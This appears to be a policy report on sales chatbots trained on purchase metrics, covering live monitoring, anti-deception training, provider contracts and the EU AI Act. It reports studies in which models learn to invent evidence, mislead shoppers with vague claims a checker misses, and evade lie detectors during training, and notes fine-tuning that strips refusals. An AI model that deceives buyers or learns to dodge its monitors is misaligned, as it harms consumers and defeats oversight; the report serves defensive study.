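A test before release can miss lies that appear only with certain shoppers, so a provider would learn more by checking real conversations. But those conversations may include people's addresses, debts and illnesses, and a bank or clinic may have no right to let another company's staff read them. Microsoft lets customers who meet additional criteria apply to stop it from storing conversations and having people review them, though automated review may continue. Microsoft acknowledges that without human review, detection "may be less accurate".

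Closer monitoring would also intrude on the people it is supposed to protect. Suppose a retailer's chatbot had 100,000 conversations a month, with one pitch in each, and 1.43% of the pitches were misleading. A judge that caught every misleading pitch but wrongly flagged 1% of the honest ones would flag about 2,400 conversations a month, about 1,000 of them honest. If employees read all the flagged conversations, they would see a lot of private information to check one customer's chatbot.

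Confidentiality is a much weaker objection to testing before release. The shoppers in such a test are invented, and the broadband company already shows its contract terms to anyone who signs up. Keeping a count of failures in each category would also reveal little about the customer's data. Confidentiality is a good reason for Microsoft not to keep copies of training files, but it doesn't justify deleting the test scores.

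Live monitoring could be less intrusive too. Microsoft's automated review already processes suspicious conversations without storing them. A similar system could compare a chatbot's replies with the seller's terms and keep only a monthly count of contradictions. The count wouldn't identify the misled shoppers, and the system's mistakes would inflate it. But if the count jumped after the seller released a new version of the model, the host would have a specific reason to ask for the conversations, provided its contract let it audit them.

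## Training methods that limit deceptive selling

A deployment gate can reject a dishonest model only after the customer has paid to train it. Changing how the model is trained could instead stop it from learning to mislead shoppers. Of the methods researchers have tested, those that change the reward reduce deception the most, but they depend on a checker that recognises it.

### Instructions and honest examples

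Wei and colleagues, whose model learned to invent evidence while playing a courtroom prosecutor, tried the easiest remedy first. They wrote a longer prompt that defined all 42 persuasion strategies from their analysis and forbade the 11 misaligned ones. Before any reinforcement learning, this prompt reduced the number of forbidden strategies per trial by 6.2% for Qwen3-4B and 13.8% for Qwen3-8B.

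They also fine-tuned the models on 614 clean trials, in which an AI judge had found no forbidden strategy. Training each model on its own clean trials produced a reduction of 19.2% for the smaller model and 27.2% for the larger one. Training on clean trials by the stronger GPT-5.4-mini produced a reduction of 45.1% for the smaller model and 16.4% for the larger one.

These gains faded once the researchers rewarded the models only for persuading the juror. After 100 steps, the models that had learned from GPT-5.4-mini kept part of their advantage, but the others had largely gone back to the forbidden strategies. They mentioned the ban in their written reasoning but broke it in their arguments. A shop that writes "never mislead the customer" in its model's prompt and then trains the model on sales alone should expect a similar result.

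Telling a model to be honest can make it more misleading. In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) had models persuade simulated buyers to view a house, and scored how misinformed each conversation left the buyer. When they told Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to be honest, its score worsened from 0.68 to 0.75. The same instruction improved Gemma 2's score from 0.40 to 0.33.

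### Penalties in the reward

Wei and colleagues then had an AI judge deduct 0.3 points for every forbidden strategy the prosecutor used in a trial. The prosecutor still earned points for persuading the juror.

The table shows the results after 200 steps. Persuasion is the average shift in the juror's estimate of guilt.

| Model and preparation | Forbidden strategies per trial | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|
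| Qwen3-4B, longer prompt only | -56.7% | +27.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, longer prompt only | -55.3% | +26.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, after GPT-5.4-mini's clean trials | -72.1% | +31.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, after GPT-5.4-mini's clean trials | -60.5% | +48.5% |

The penalised models still became more persuasive, so a business would benefit from the training, but much less than from training without a penalty. Training without a penalty raised persuasion by about 76% for the smaller model and 132% for the larger one (with the shorter prompt). The pattern was similar for a 14-billion-parameter model. The penalty also reduced the use of forbidden strategies when the models sold houses or gave nutrition advice.

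The penalty worked better against coercion, such as dictating the verdict, than against false or distorted claims, possibly because it counted each strategy only once per trial. A prosecutor lost 0.3 points whether it invented one witness or six. A sales grader would work better if it deducted points for each false claim.

The same judge imposed the penalties and later counted the forbidden strategies, so some of the improvement could come from models learning to avoid detection. Doctoral students reviewed 30 trials, including some by penalised models, and mostly agreed with the judge. This is evidence against large-scale evasion, but 30 trials are too few to rule it out.

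Training had also made the models worse at recognising their own inventions, so Wei and colleagues tried to teach them to do this. During training, they had the prosecutor label statements as true or false. The statements included its own inventions, real evidence, paraphrases of that evidence, and copies of it with one detail changed. The models became almost perfect at spotting inventions but used about as many forbidden strategies as models without this training. The penalised models used fewer forbidden strategies but did not become much better at spotting inventions. A provider therefore learns little about a sales model's honesty by testing whether it can tell true claims from false ones.

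### How large the penalty must be

The broadband company could add a penalty to its purchase predictor by having a checker compare each reply with the contract:

reward = predicted purchase rate − λ × flag

The flag is 1 if the checker finds a false claim and 0 otherwise, and λ is the size of the penalty. The false promise of free cancellation had a predicted purchase rate of 0.08, which is 0.03 higher than the rate for the best true replies. If the checker catches 60% of lies and never flags a true reply, the lie's average score is 0.08 − 0.6λ. This falls below the true replies' score of 0.05 once λ exceeds 0.05. If the checker also wrongly flagged 10% of true replies, λ would have to exceed 0.06, because the penalty would lower the average score of true replies too.

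A bigger penalty can't always compensate for a weak checker. GRPO divides by the spread of the scores in each group, so in a group of four, no reply's advantage can fall below about -1.73, however large its penalty. In the broadband example, the lie has an advantage of +1.67 whenever the checker misses it. If the checker catches fewer than about 49% of such lies, the gains outweigh the losses on average, and training makes the lie more common whatever the value of λ. Subtracting the penalty after the division would remove this limit.

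The checker's 60% catch rate is also an average, and training can lower it. Suppose the model misleads the shopper in two ways. Two thirds of the time it says, "Yes, you can cancel whenever you like at no cost", which the checker catches in 90% of cases. Otherwise it says, "You'll never feel tied down with us", which sells equally well and is never caught. With λ at 0.06, the blunt promise earns an average reward of 0.026 and the vague one earns 0.08, so training replaces the blunt promise with the vague one.

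| Share of misleading replies that are vague | Misleading replies caught | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|
| One third | 60% | More than 0.05 |
| Two thirds | 30% | More than 0.10 |
| Nine tenths | 9% | More than 0.33 |
| All | 0% | No penalty is enough |

The last column compares average rewards and leaves out GRPO's limit. As the blunt lies disappear, the checker flags fewer replies, so the model would appear to be getting more honest in the company's own figures.

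In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B using a detector that looked for signs of lying in a model's internal activity. Their scheme valued an undetected lie at 2 points, a true answer at 1 and a detected lie at -1. With those values, lying scores lower on average than telling the truth once the detector catches more than a third of lies. But the models trained with GRPO mostly lied whenever it caught fewer than about 70% to 75%. Their lies nearly always passed the detector used in training, so they had probably learned which kinds it missed.

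GRPO produced mostly honest models when the detectors were better. Preference fine-tuning was also safer, with deception rates below 25% at realistic detection rates, probably because training on fixed pairs of answers doesn't let the model try new lies. Cundy and Gleave recommend using a detector that catches more than 90% of lies and keeping a second one out of training to check whether the model has adapted to the first. Their models had at most eight billion parameters, and they expect the exact thresholds to vary with the data.

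### Giving false answers no reward

The broadband company could give every flagged reply a reward of zero instead of choosing a penalty. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes a strict rule of this kind for factual answers, which score 1 if reliable sources support everything in them and 0 if not. In sales, a reply that passes the check could keep its predicted purchase rate as its reward. If the checker catches 60% of lies, the false promise would then earn an average reward of 0.032, below the 0.05 for the best true replies.

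This rule is simpler than a penalty but can't be made stricter. If another lie sold to 15% of shoppers, its average reward would be 0.06 even with the checker catching 60% of cases, which is still more than the truth would earn. A penalty above 0.17 would remove that advantage. The hard rule also treats a wrong delivery date the same as an invented cancellation right, and one mistake by the checker removes the whole reward for a long and otherwise useful reply.

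However, *Baichuan-M3* (2026), which describes a medical model, warns that a penalty based on the share of claims that are false is open to reward hacking in long answers. A model could, for example, dilute the penalty by adding harmless true claims. If one of a reply's two claims is false, adding eight true ones reduces the false share from 50% to 10%. Baichuan-M3's training varies the strength of the penalty with how well an answer does its main task. A seller who copied this could penalize false claims most heavily in the replies most likely to sell, where lying is most profitable.

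### Misleading a buyer without a false claim

These checks all look for false statements, but a good salesperson can mislead without making any. In one of Abdulhai and colleagues' examples, a shopper wants a light laptop with a touchscreen and a long battery life, and the laptop being sold has none of these. When the shopper asks about a touchscreen, the sales agent praises the "vibrant, responsive panel". By the end, the shopper believes that the laptop has all three features, even though a count of deceptive statements comes to zero.

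Abdulhai and colleagues therefore measure what the buyer believes, using a language model to estimate those beliefs:

belief misalignment = (error in the buyer's beliefs after the chat − error before) / number of seller's messages

They then rescale the result to between 0 and 1. Across 60 conversations, this measure had a correlation of 0.79 with human ratings, compared with 0.61 for a count of false statements.

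The researchers then used belief misalignment as a training signal for a model that sold houses over several turns. Reinforcement learning with PPO reduced misalignment to 0.11, compared with 0.49 for the standard Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a drop of 77.6%. The sales success score was also lower, at 0.40 instead of 0.53. Abdulhai and colleagues don't consider this a significant sacrifice, and scores varied widely between conversations, but many shops would object to losing a quarter of their success. Supervised fine-tuning on a filtered set of conversations reduced misalignment less, to 0.25, but left the success score almost unchanged at 0.52.

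The broadband company could use the same idea against "You'll never feel tied down with us". After each reply, a simulated shopper would answer the question "Could you leave in month seven without paying?", and the grader would compare the answer with the contract. This would catch the vague version that the claim checker missed. But the simulated shopper is another model, and the sales model could learn to exploit its weaknesses too.

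### Limits on drift and added safety data

Other methods don't require anyone to identify a lie. The first is the KL penalty, the limit on drift from the original model that is built into GRPO. (KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions.) A coefficient, β, sets its strength. If training runs until the reward and the penalty balance, the odds of choosing the lie over the best true reply are:

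new odds = original odds × e^(extra reward / β)

The extra reward for the broadband lie is 0.03. With β at 0.1, this raises the odds of lying by only 35%, but with β at 0.01, it makes them 20 times as high. GRPO weakens the limit further because it divides by the spread. In the example group, this turns the difference of 0.03 into 2, so β would have to be almost 70 times larger to limit the model equally well.

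Wei and colleagues used a weak KL penalty (β = 0.01) in all their reinforcement learning, and their models still learned to invent evidence. In Cundy and Gleave's experiment, a stronger penalty made models honest even with a detector that caught only about 70% of lies. A strong penalty can therefore help when the detector is mediocre, but a weak penalty provides little protection by itself.

The second method mixes ordinary, well-behaved examples into the customer's training data. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) compares the two methods as possible defaults for companies that sell fine-tuning. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on bad code and on bad legal, medical and security advice. To choose the best examples to mix in, they looked for answers to which deliberately misaligned models assigned a much lower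 probability than an aligned model did. They left out refusals, which had made the trained models' answers less coherent.

The table shows their results for the medical data and for a separate test of whether a smaller model could still learn maths through GRPO. That test used randomly selected safety examples.

| Protection | Harmful answers to general questions | Harmful medical answers | Maths accuracy |
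|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.8% | 51.7% | 90.7% |
| KL penalty, β = 0.1 | 1.6% | 35.8% | 87.7% |
| 5% safety examples | 1.5% | 52.4% | 91.3% |

Both methods almost eliminated the spread of bad behaviour to other subjects. The safety examples added only about 5% to the cost of training, but they did not stop the model from giving bad medical advice. Kaczér and colleagues count this as an advantage, because they wanted a method that lets customers teach a model unusual behaviour. A sales model, however, would still learn the false promises in the customer's data. Williams and colleagues had a similar problem when they mixed safety examples into training on user feedback, because the training still rewarded harmful behaviour.

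The KL penalty reduced the bad advice, but it can block useful new skills as well as bad behaviour. When Kaczér and colleagues swapped the meanings of arithmetic symbols, models with the penalty got at most 1% of the problems right, compared with 30% to 38% without it. The penalty didn't cause this problem on questions in Faroese, where the score rose slightly. In the maths test, raising β to 1 left the model at 61.3%, below its accuracy before training. The maths test measured only learning, so the evidence that safety examples prevent wider damage comes from supervised fine-tuning.

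### What a provider or host could impose

| Measure | Information needed | Who could impose it |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | The original model | A host that runs the training loop |
| Safety examples | A general dataset | A host that runs the training loop |
| Honest sales examples | Fictional products | The provider before release, or the host |
| Penalty for false claims or beliefs | Facts about the real products | A host that controls the reward, if the customer supplies the facts |

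On Bedrock, Amazon runs the training, so it could make any of these methods a fixed part of the service. Tinker's customers write their own training code, so Thinking Machines has less control, but it could still measure how far a saved model has drifted. If the customer downloads the weights, only the customer can apply these methods during training. A provider that isn't the host can teach its model to sell honestly before releasing it, but Wei and colleagues' results suggest that training on sales would soon undo much of that.

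None of these measures requires sales data. To penalise the false promise of free cancellation, a host needs the model's reply and the broadband contract, but not buyers' names or the formula that predicts purchases. The customer's grader can return its score as usual, and the host can subtract the penalty from that score. AWS could adapt its optional faithfulness template for this purpose and require it for every job that trains a model to sell.

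If the customer multiplied all its scores by ten, the lie would gain 0.3 instead of 0.03, and a fixed penalty of 0.06 would be too small to offset the gain. Subtracting the penalty after GRPO has rescaled the scores solves this problem too, because the customer's choice of scale then has no effect. The host should also run a second checker, not used in training, on the customer's own prompts. General benchmarks can miss the harm, so Williams and colleagues recommend inspecting answers to the kinds of prompts used in training, which a host already has.

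If a customer won't share even its product descriptions, the host could alternate the customer's training batches with its own, in which the model sells fictional products and is penalised for misleading the buyer. The effect of Wei and colleagues' penalty carried over from criminal trials to house selling. But nobody has tested whether the effect lasts when every other batch rewards the opposite behaviour, so the host would still need to test the finished model.

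Making safety examples 5% of the training data adds little enough to a training job that the host can do it every time. A KL penalty also makes sense as a default, except for customers whose tasks differ greatly from anything the original model can do. When a customer trains on conversion metrics, the host should also penalize misleading replies, because the other two measures don't remove the reward for lying.

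## What the contracts say

A provider can forbid dishonest selling in its contract even if it never tests a sales model for honesty. OpenAI, Anthropic and AWS all ban some forms of deception and make the customer responsible for checking what the model tells people. But their usage policies don't limit what a customer may reward in training, so the broadband company could reward its model for predicted purchases without breaking any of them, at least until the model began to lie.

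When a business signs up, it accepts several documents, including a usage policy that lists forbidden uses and a main agreement that covers suspension, liability and lawsuits. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) took effect on 20 November 2026. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect eight days earlier, according to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms. AWS (2025) last updated its Responsible AI Policy on 13 January 2025, almost a year before it began offering reinforcement fine-tuning on Bedrock.

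### Bans on deception

OpenAI doesn't let customers use its services to "manipulate or deceive people" or to exploit their vulnerabilities. Anthropic bans products that use "subliminal, manipulative, or deceptive techniques to distort behavior by impairing decision-making". AWS bans the use of its AI services "for intentional disinformation or deception", and the ban also covers other developers' models on its platforms.

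The word "intentional" in AWS's wording could help a company that trains a model on a conversion metric. The broadband company wanted more sales, and the false promise of free cancellation was a side effect, so the company could argue that it never meant to deceive anyone. That argument would get weaker once complaints arrived and the company kept the model running.

OpenAI's ban doesn't mention intent, so it covers the false promise more easily. Anthropic's ban is harder to apply, because a single wrong answer about a contract may not count as a "technique" that impairs decision-making. Another Anthropic rule, which forbids misleading information about an organisation or its procedures, fits the false promise better, although Anthropic lists it under disinformation.

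None of these policies has a rule on optimising for sales, clicks or retention. The closest rules for an app that rewards its chatbot for bringing people back are OpenAI's rule on exploiting people's vulnerabilities and a similar Anthropic rule that covers age, disability and circumstances. OpenAI's November 2026 revision clarified its rules on rival models, children, high-stakes decisions, national security and companies that resell access, but added nothing about commercial training targets.

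### Limits on prompts and on graders

Anthropic does limit what businesses can do with a prompt. Its constitution for Claude, which it published in January 2026 and uses in training, lets businesses adjust Claude but not turn it against users' basic interests. If the broadband company wrote "tell shoppers they can cancel for free" in its system prompt, knowing that was false, Claude should refuse to say it.

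This protection depends on how Anthropic trained the model, and a customer's fine-tuning can change the model's behavior. The constitution covers general-access models, and it isn't clear that these include a version of Claude that one company trains for its own shoppers. The fine-tuning clause in Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* deals with the ownership and use of the training data. It places no rule like the constitution's on the examples or rewards a customer chooses.

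The usage policy still applies to the finished chatbot, so Anthropic could act against a fine-tuned Claude that deceived people, but only after finding out about it. When the constitution works, the model prevents the deception by refusing the instruction to lie to the shopper.

OpenAI has a detailed rule about rewards, which protects its own business. The rule bars customers from using OpenAI's models to supply training data, scores, preferences or rewards for models "intended as alternatives to or substitutes for" its own. This could affect businesses leaving its fine-tuning platform. For example, a shop appears to break the rule if it replaces its old GPT-4.1 mini chatbot with a Qwen model trained on that chatbot's answers.

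The same rule could hinder honesty training. Suppose the shop had a GPT model compare Qwen's replies with the product catalogue and deduct points for false claims. Those deductions are also a training signal from an OpenAI model, so OpenAI's policy might forbid them unless the shop's agreement made an exception. The rule would not affect a shop that used its own purchase predictor as the grader and had no honesty check.

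A provider could write a short rule that lets customers reward sales but forbids any grader that regularly scores false replies above true ones. A host could enforce this by testing the grader on pairs of true and false replies.

### Who has to check the answers

The table compares the usage policies and main agreements of OpenAI and Anthropic with AWS's Responsible AI Policy.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AWS |
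|---|---|---|---|
| Rule on sales or retention as a training target | None | None | None |
| Who evaluates the model's answers | Customer | Customer | Customer |
| Extra duties for high-stakes uses | Human review | Review by a qualified person, and disclosure that AI was involved | Risk assessment, human oversight and testing |
| Customer's duty to answer questions about its use | None stated | Yes, if the request is reasonable | Yes |

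OpenAI's May 2025 Services Agreement makes the customer "solely responsible for all use of the Outputs" and for evaluating their accuracy. It doesn't specify how many answers to test or how many false ones are too many. A shop owner who asked the chatbot ten questions and liked the answers could claim to have evaluated it, even though a ten-question test has about a 90% chance of missing a false claim that appears in 1% of replies.

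The stricter duties mostly don't apply to ordinary shopping. AWS requires testing for "consequential decisions", which include lending and financial advice. Anthropic requires a qualified person to review a personal recommendation to buy a particular investment before the client receives it. A bank that trained Claude with rewards for selling funds would need an adviser to check each recommendation. A mattress shop or broadband company can let the model talk to shoppers unsupervised.

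Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which date from June 2025 according to ConductAtlas, also require customers to warn their users not to rely on factual claims without checking them. This warning doesn't stop training from favouring the lie. A shopper who followed it would find the minimum term in the broadband contract, but most people ask a chatbot about a contract because they don't want to read it.

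AWS goes further and makes "you and your end users" responsible for decisions made and advice given. Read literally, this would make the shopper partly responsible for relying on the chatbot's advice, but AWS can't impose that responsibility by contract because the shopper never agreed to its policy.

Microsoft gives the most detailed advice on testing. Its *Overview of responsible AI practices for Azure OpenAI models* recommends that customers list possible harms, measure how often they occur, reduce them and measure again. It also suggests a plan for withdrawing a faulty system and a button for reporting inaccurate answers. Microsoft's own engineers must follow the standard behind this advice, but for customers the advice is optional. A business that followed it for a sales chatbot would have a good chance of discovering any false promises the chatbot made.

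### Inspection and suspension

Anthropic and AWS can require customers to explain how they use a model, so either could ask the broadband company what its grader rewards. OpenAI's 2025 agreement doesn't require customers to answer such questions, but it lets OpenAI use a customer's content to enforce its policies and prevent abuse.

A provider can set aside confidentiality when it considers a risk serious enough. Anthropic normally can't see what customers send to Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud. But it can designate certain "Covered Models" and then keep and review conversations with them for safety, including on other companies' clouds, even if it had promised a customer not to retain its data. According to ConductAtlas, AWS clarified in June 2026 that Bedrock stores inputs and outputs of some models for up to 30 days to detect abuse. Providers could write similar terms for models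 that customers train on conversion metrics.

Providers also have broad power to suspend customers. Anthropic can do so if it reasonably believes the customer is breaking its usage policy. OpenAI can do so because of a violation, a legal requirement or a "Security Emergency", which it defines broadly enough to include a credible risk of harm to a third party. A chatbot that misled thousands of subscribers about exit fees might qualify as an emergency, in which case OpenAI wouldn't have to show that the company broke a particular rule.

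If OpenAI suspends or terminates a customer, its agreement lets it share information about content that broke the rules where this is reasonably necessary to protect a third party. It could therefore tell a consumer regulator about the false promises, but the agreement doesn't oblige it to. OpenAI has to delete the customer's content within 30 days of the end of the contract, with exceptions for rule-breaking content and legal requirements. Some of the evidence may therefore be gone by the time a subscriber discovers the exit fee in month seven.

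### Caps and indemnities

Both OpenAI and Anthropic limit their liability to what the customer paid them in the previous 12 months. OpenAI makes exceptions for gross negligence and wilful misconduct. ConductAtlas lists the same cap in the newer version of OpenAI's agreement, dated 1 January 2026. For services in beta, Anthropic's limit is $1,000 or 12 months' fees, whichever is lower, while OpenAI accepts no liability.

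An indemnity is a promise to pay when an outsider sues the other party. The cap doesn't apply to indemnities, and OpenAI's are lopsided. OpenAI protects customers against claims that its services infringe intellectual property, such as copyright, while customers have to protect OpenAI against any outsider's claim related to their application, its inputs or the model's outputs.

Suppose the broadband company pays OpenAI $20,000 a year, and 500 subscribers who believed the chatbot each pay a $200 exit fee. If the company refunds the $100,000 and then shows that OpenAI was partly at fault, it can usually recover at most $20,000 from OpenAI. If the subscribers instead sue OpenAI and win $100,000, the company has to reimburse OpenAI for the $100,000 and its reasonable legal fees.

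Anthropic asks less of its customers. They must cover claims related to their data, or to uses that break Anthropic's policies or its restrictions on competing and copying. They don't have to pay to the extent that a claim arises from Anthropic breaking the law or the agreement. OpenAI's 2025 agreement has no similar exception. A provider that can pass the whole cost of a lawsuit to its customer has less reason to pay for an honesty test.

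Providers' indemnities become less certain after fine-tuning. OpenAI's older *Business terms* excluded claims arising from "fine-tuning, customization, or modification" by anyone other than OpenAI. The 2025 version mentions only "modification", and Anthropic also excludes modifications made by the customer. It isn't clear whether training on the provider's machines counts as the customer's modification, because the customer chooses the data but the provider's software changes the weights.

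Fine-tuning doesn't seem to end OpenAI's separate protection for outputs. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, withdraws that protection if the customer had no right to use its fine-tuning files. This exclusion would be unnecessary if fine-tuning alone ended the protection. Customers also lose the protection if they ignore OpenAI's safety features.

Under a May 2026 version of its Service Terms, AWS indemnifies customers for the output of several Nova models, including custom versions built with its Nova Forge service. The terms don't list Qwen or gpt-oss, so a business that trains either one on Bedrock doesn't get this indemnity.

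The providers' indemnities cover intellectual property, so even a business customer that never changed the model would have no protection against a misled shopper's claim about a false promise.

### What an open-weight licence can require

If the broadband company trains an open-weight model on Bedrock, it has to follow AWS's policy and possibly the developer's terms. If it downloads the weights and trains them on its own computers, only the developer's licence applies.

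A licence is permission to copy and use a model under certain conditions. OpenAI released gpt-oss and Alibaba released Qwen3 under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that lets anyone modify the models and make money from them. People who pass a model on have to include the licence and mark the files they changed, but the licence doesn't require them to test the model or use it honestly. It also disclaims warranties and most liability. Meta's Llama licences are stricter and include a policy against intentionally deceiving people.

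A developer could add more conditions, such as requiring an honesty test before a model is used for sales, and withdraw permission from anyone who skipped it. But it would have to take the customer's word for the results. It can't inspect the grader, test the trained model before release or switch it off. If it learned of a breach, it could go to court, but the chatbot would keep answering shoppers in the meantime.

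### Whether anyone would enforce the ban

OpenAI relies on its terms more than it used to. Fortune (2025) reported that in April 2025 the company stopped testing models for persuasion and manipulation risks before release. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, said it was a mistake to downgrade deception. An anonymous safety researcher thought it reasonable to handle malicious persuasion through the terms of service, partly because it is hard to test for in advance.

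The researcher has a point about persuasion in general, since testers can't easily say when an argument becomes manipulative. But they can check claims about a product against the contract. Terms of service also work best against people who know they are doing something wrong, and the broadband company may sincerely believe its chatbot is just good at selling.

A ban on deception also does little if the provider doesn't check for false sales claims. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* describes how the company revokes access when it detects that someone may be planning violence, but a polite false promise about a contract contains no sign of violence to detect.

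Complaints could fill some of this gap, but shoppers have no easy way to send them to the provider. OpenAI offers a reporting feature for custom chatbots inside ChatGPT, which doesn't help someone on a broadband company's website. Anthropic publishes an email address for reports of inaccurate or harmful answers. It requires businesses to tell people they are talking to an AI, but not that the AI is Claude, so a misled shopper may not know to write to Anthropic.

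The subscriber can't enforce the ban either. OpenAI's agreement gives no rights to third parties, so a subscriber can't sue the broadband company for breaking OpenAI's rules. By the same logic, the liability cap and the arbitration clause bind only the two companies, and any claim the subscriber has against either company must come from the law.

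## Regulators' rules on modified models and deceptive selling

A regulator can act against a company without being a party to any contract. When a chatbot misleads shoppers, the relevant rules are the EU's AI Act and consumer-protection law. The AI Act places duties on the "provider" of an AI model or system. Fine-tuning can transfer that role to the customer, but in practice, fine-tuning for sales almost never makes a business the model's provider. Consumer-protection law governs what businesses tell people, with or without AI. It applies to a business whose chatbot gives shoppers false information, but it covers the companies that supplied and trained the model only in narrow circumstances.

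### When a customer becomes the provider

The AI Act regulates models and systems separately. The European Commission says a model becomes a system once someone adds other components, such as a user interface. If the broadband company builds a chatbot on Qwen3 32B and runs it under its own name, it is probably the provider of that system, even if it does no fine-tuning. For an ordinary sales chatbot, this brings few duties, mainly making sure shoppers know they are talking to an AI.

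The provider of a general-purpose model must also document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act doesn't specify when a company that modifies such a model takes on these duties, so the European Commission (2025) published guidelines in July. The Commission regards a customer as the provider of the modified model only if the changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the risk of large-scale harm that the Act associates with the most advanced models). Its indicator of such a change is that the customer's training used more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

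The European Commission expects this to happen only in "exceptional circumstances", according to its *General FAQ*. The guidelines aren't legally binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could interpret the Act differently, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

A customer that crossed the threshold would have duties only for its own modification. It would have to document the changes and the new training data, but not test whether the model's statements to shoppers are true. If the original model had systemic risk, the customer would also have to notify the Commission, then assess and reduce that risk.

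On a hosted service, it isn't always clear who modified the model. The Commission suggests in a footnote that control of the weights may be an important factor. OpenAI keeps the weights of models that customers fine-tune on its platform, so it might count as the company that modified them. The Commission treats later versions by the same provider as part of the same model, so OpenAI's existing duties would then cover the fine-tuned version. It's unclear from the footnote who counts as the modifier when a shop fine-tunes Alibaba's model on Amazon's machines.

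The law firm Orrick notes in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) that neither the Act nor the guidelines assign responsibility for a modified model that falls below the threshold for counting as new. Orrick infers that the original provider stays responsible, unless the customer markets the modified model under its own name. But customers have no duty under the Act to tell the provider what they changed, so Orrick advises providers to demand reports and audit rights in their contracts.

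That advice doesn't help Alibaba, which may never hear from a shop that downloads Qwen. A developer that adds conditions to an open licence could also lose its exemption from some of the Act's documentation duties. The Commission accepts limits on uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, but a rule about honest selling might not qualify.

### How far fine-tuning falls below the threshold

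The Commission offers a formula for estimating the computing used to train a large language model:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The parameters are the model's weights. For each token, training takes roughly two operations per weight to process the text and four to work out how the weight should change. A model with 32 billion parameters, trained on 36 trillion tokens, therefore used:

6 × 32 billion × 36 trillion ≈ 6.9 × 10²⁴ operations

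A third of this is 2.3 × 10²⁴. Suppose the broadband company fine-tunes the model on one billion tokens, which is a million chats of 1,000 tokens each:

6 × 32 billion × 1 billion ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations

This is about 12,000 times below the threshold. To reach it, the company would need to train on 12 trillion tokens, a third of the original 36 trillion, because the number of parameters is the same in both calculations. Even at $0.40 per million tokens, the lowest price on Tinker, the training would cost $4.8 million.

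A customer that can't find out or estimate the original figure uses a fixed threshold instead. The threshold is 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations if the original model has systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² if it doesn't. The broadband company's training would still be about 170 times too small to reach the lower one.

Reinforcement fine-tuning and rejection fine-tuning also use computing to generate replies. Whether this computing counts toward the total depends on the model. For models with systemic risk, the total includes generating any training data that isn't public, even discarded samples. In the Commission's example, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 has to count the computing for all 100. For other models, only computing that directly contributes to updating the weights counts. The Act presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations. The 32-billion-parameter model is below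 that threshold, so the company could probably leave out the computing used to generate replies.

Counting them would make little difference. Generating a token takes about a third as much compute as training on it, because generation doesn't update the weights.

| What the company does | Operations, including generation | Times below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Trains on 1 billion tokens of existing chats | 1.9 × 10²⁰ | 12,000 |
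| Generates 1 billion tokens and trains on all of them | 2.6 × 10²⁰ | 9,000 |
| Generates 4 billion tokens and trains on the best quarter | 4.5 × 10²⁰ | 5,100 |

The Commission excludes computing used to train reward models. Building the purchase predictor would therefore add nothing to the total.

A business can calculate in advance whether it will cross a threshold based on computing, and small companies avoid paperwork for routine changes. The Commission describes the threshold as forward-looking and may revise it as customers use more computing. But computing measures the size of a training job, and a small job can change a model's behaviour a great deal. Guo and colleagues needed only 100 ordinary examples to make Llama-3.1-8B answer most dangerous requests. Meta trained that model on about 15 trillion tokens. Even if the 100 examples came to 100,000 tokens, a generous estimate, the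 fine-tuning would have used 50 million times less computing than the threshold.

### Classifying models by behaviour

An alternative is to compare what the model does before and after the modification. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) propose two ways to do this in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study written for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service. The study doesn't represent the Commission's position.

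Their preferred method gives each version a score for its capabilities in four broad cognitive domains and adds up the differences:

distance = Σ |capability before − capability after|

The modified model would count as new if the distance exceeded a limit, which Pacchiardi and colleagues leave to policymakers. They prefer this method because the Act defines general-purpose models by the wide range of tasks they can do, and a broad profile shows whether that range has changed.

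It would probably miss a dishonest sales model, though. A model can become more willing to lie without getting better or worse at anything else, in which case the distance would be zero. Guo and colleagues' LoRA training had a similar effect on Llama, weakening its refusals far more than its general knowledge. Pacchiardi and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest adding propensities, meaning what a model tends to do, to the profile, but they leave this for future work.

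Their other method compares the two versions' answers to each question and corrects for chance agreement. A regulator could choose questions about a subject such as consumer contracts. But the measure works best with multiple-choice questions, and Wei and colleagues found that a model that can recognise false claims may still make them. To catch the broadband model, a regulator would need a test in which it has to sell something.

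### High-risk uses and the new dates

Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a customer becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on such a system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. This applies however little computing the customer used.

Selling broadband isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so lying about the contract wouldn't bring the broadband company's chatbot under the high-risk rules. Assessing people's creditworthiness is on the list. If the company had its chatbot assess which shoppers were creditworthy enough to pay monthly, the company would become the provider of a high-risk system and would need risk management, activity logs, human oversight and a formal assessment of whether the system complies with the Act.

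Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) describes draft guidance from May 2026 under which the Commission would treat high-risk uses as intended if a provider presents a system as broadly useful and doesn't exclude them. Companies that sell general-purpose chatbots therefore have a good reason to exclude high-risk uses such as credit decisions in their terms. A customer that ignored the exclusion would then be responsible.

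The EU postponed the high-risk rules in 2026. The amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The law did not change the other dates below.

| Rule | Applies from | Original date, if changed |
|---|---|---|
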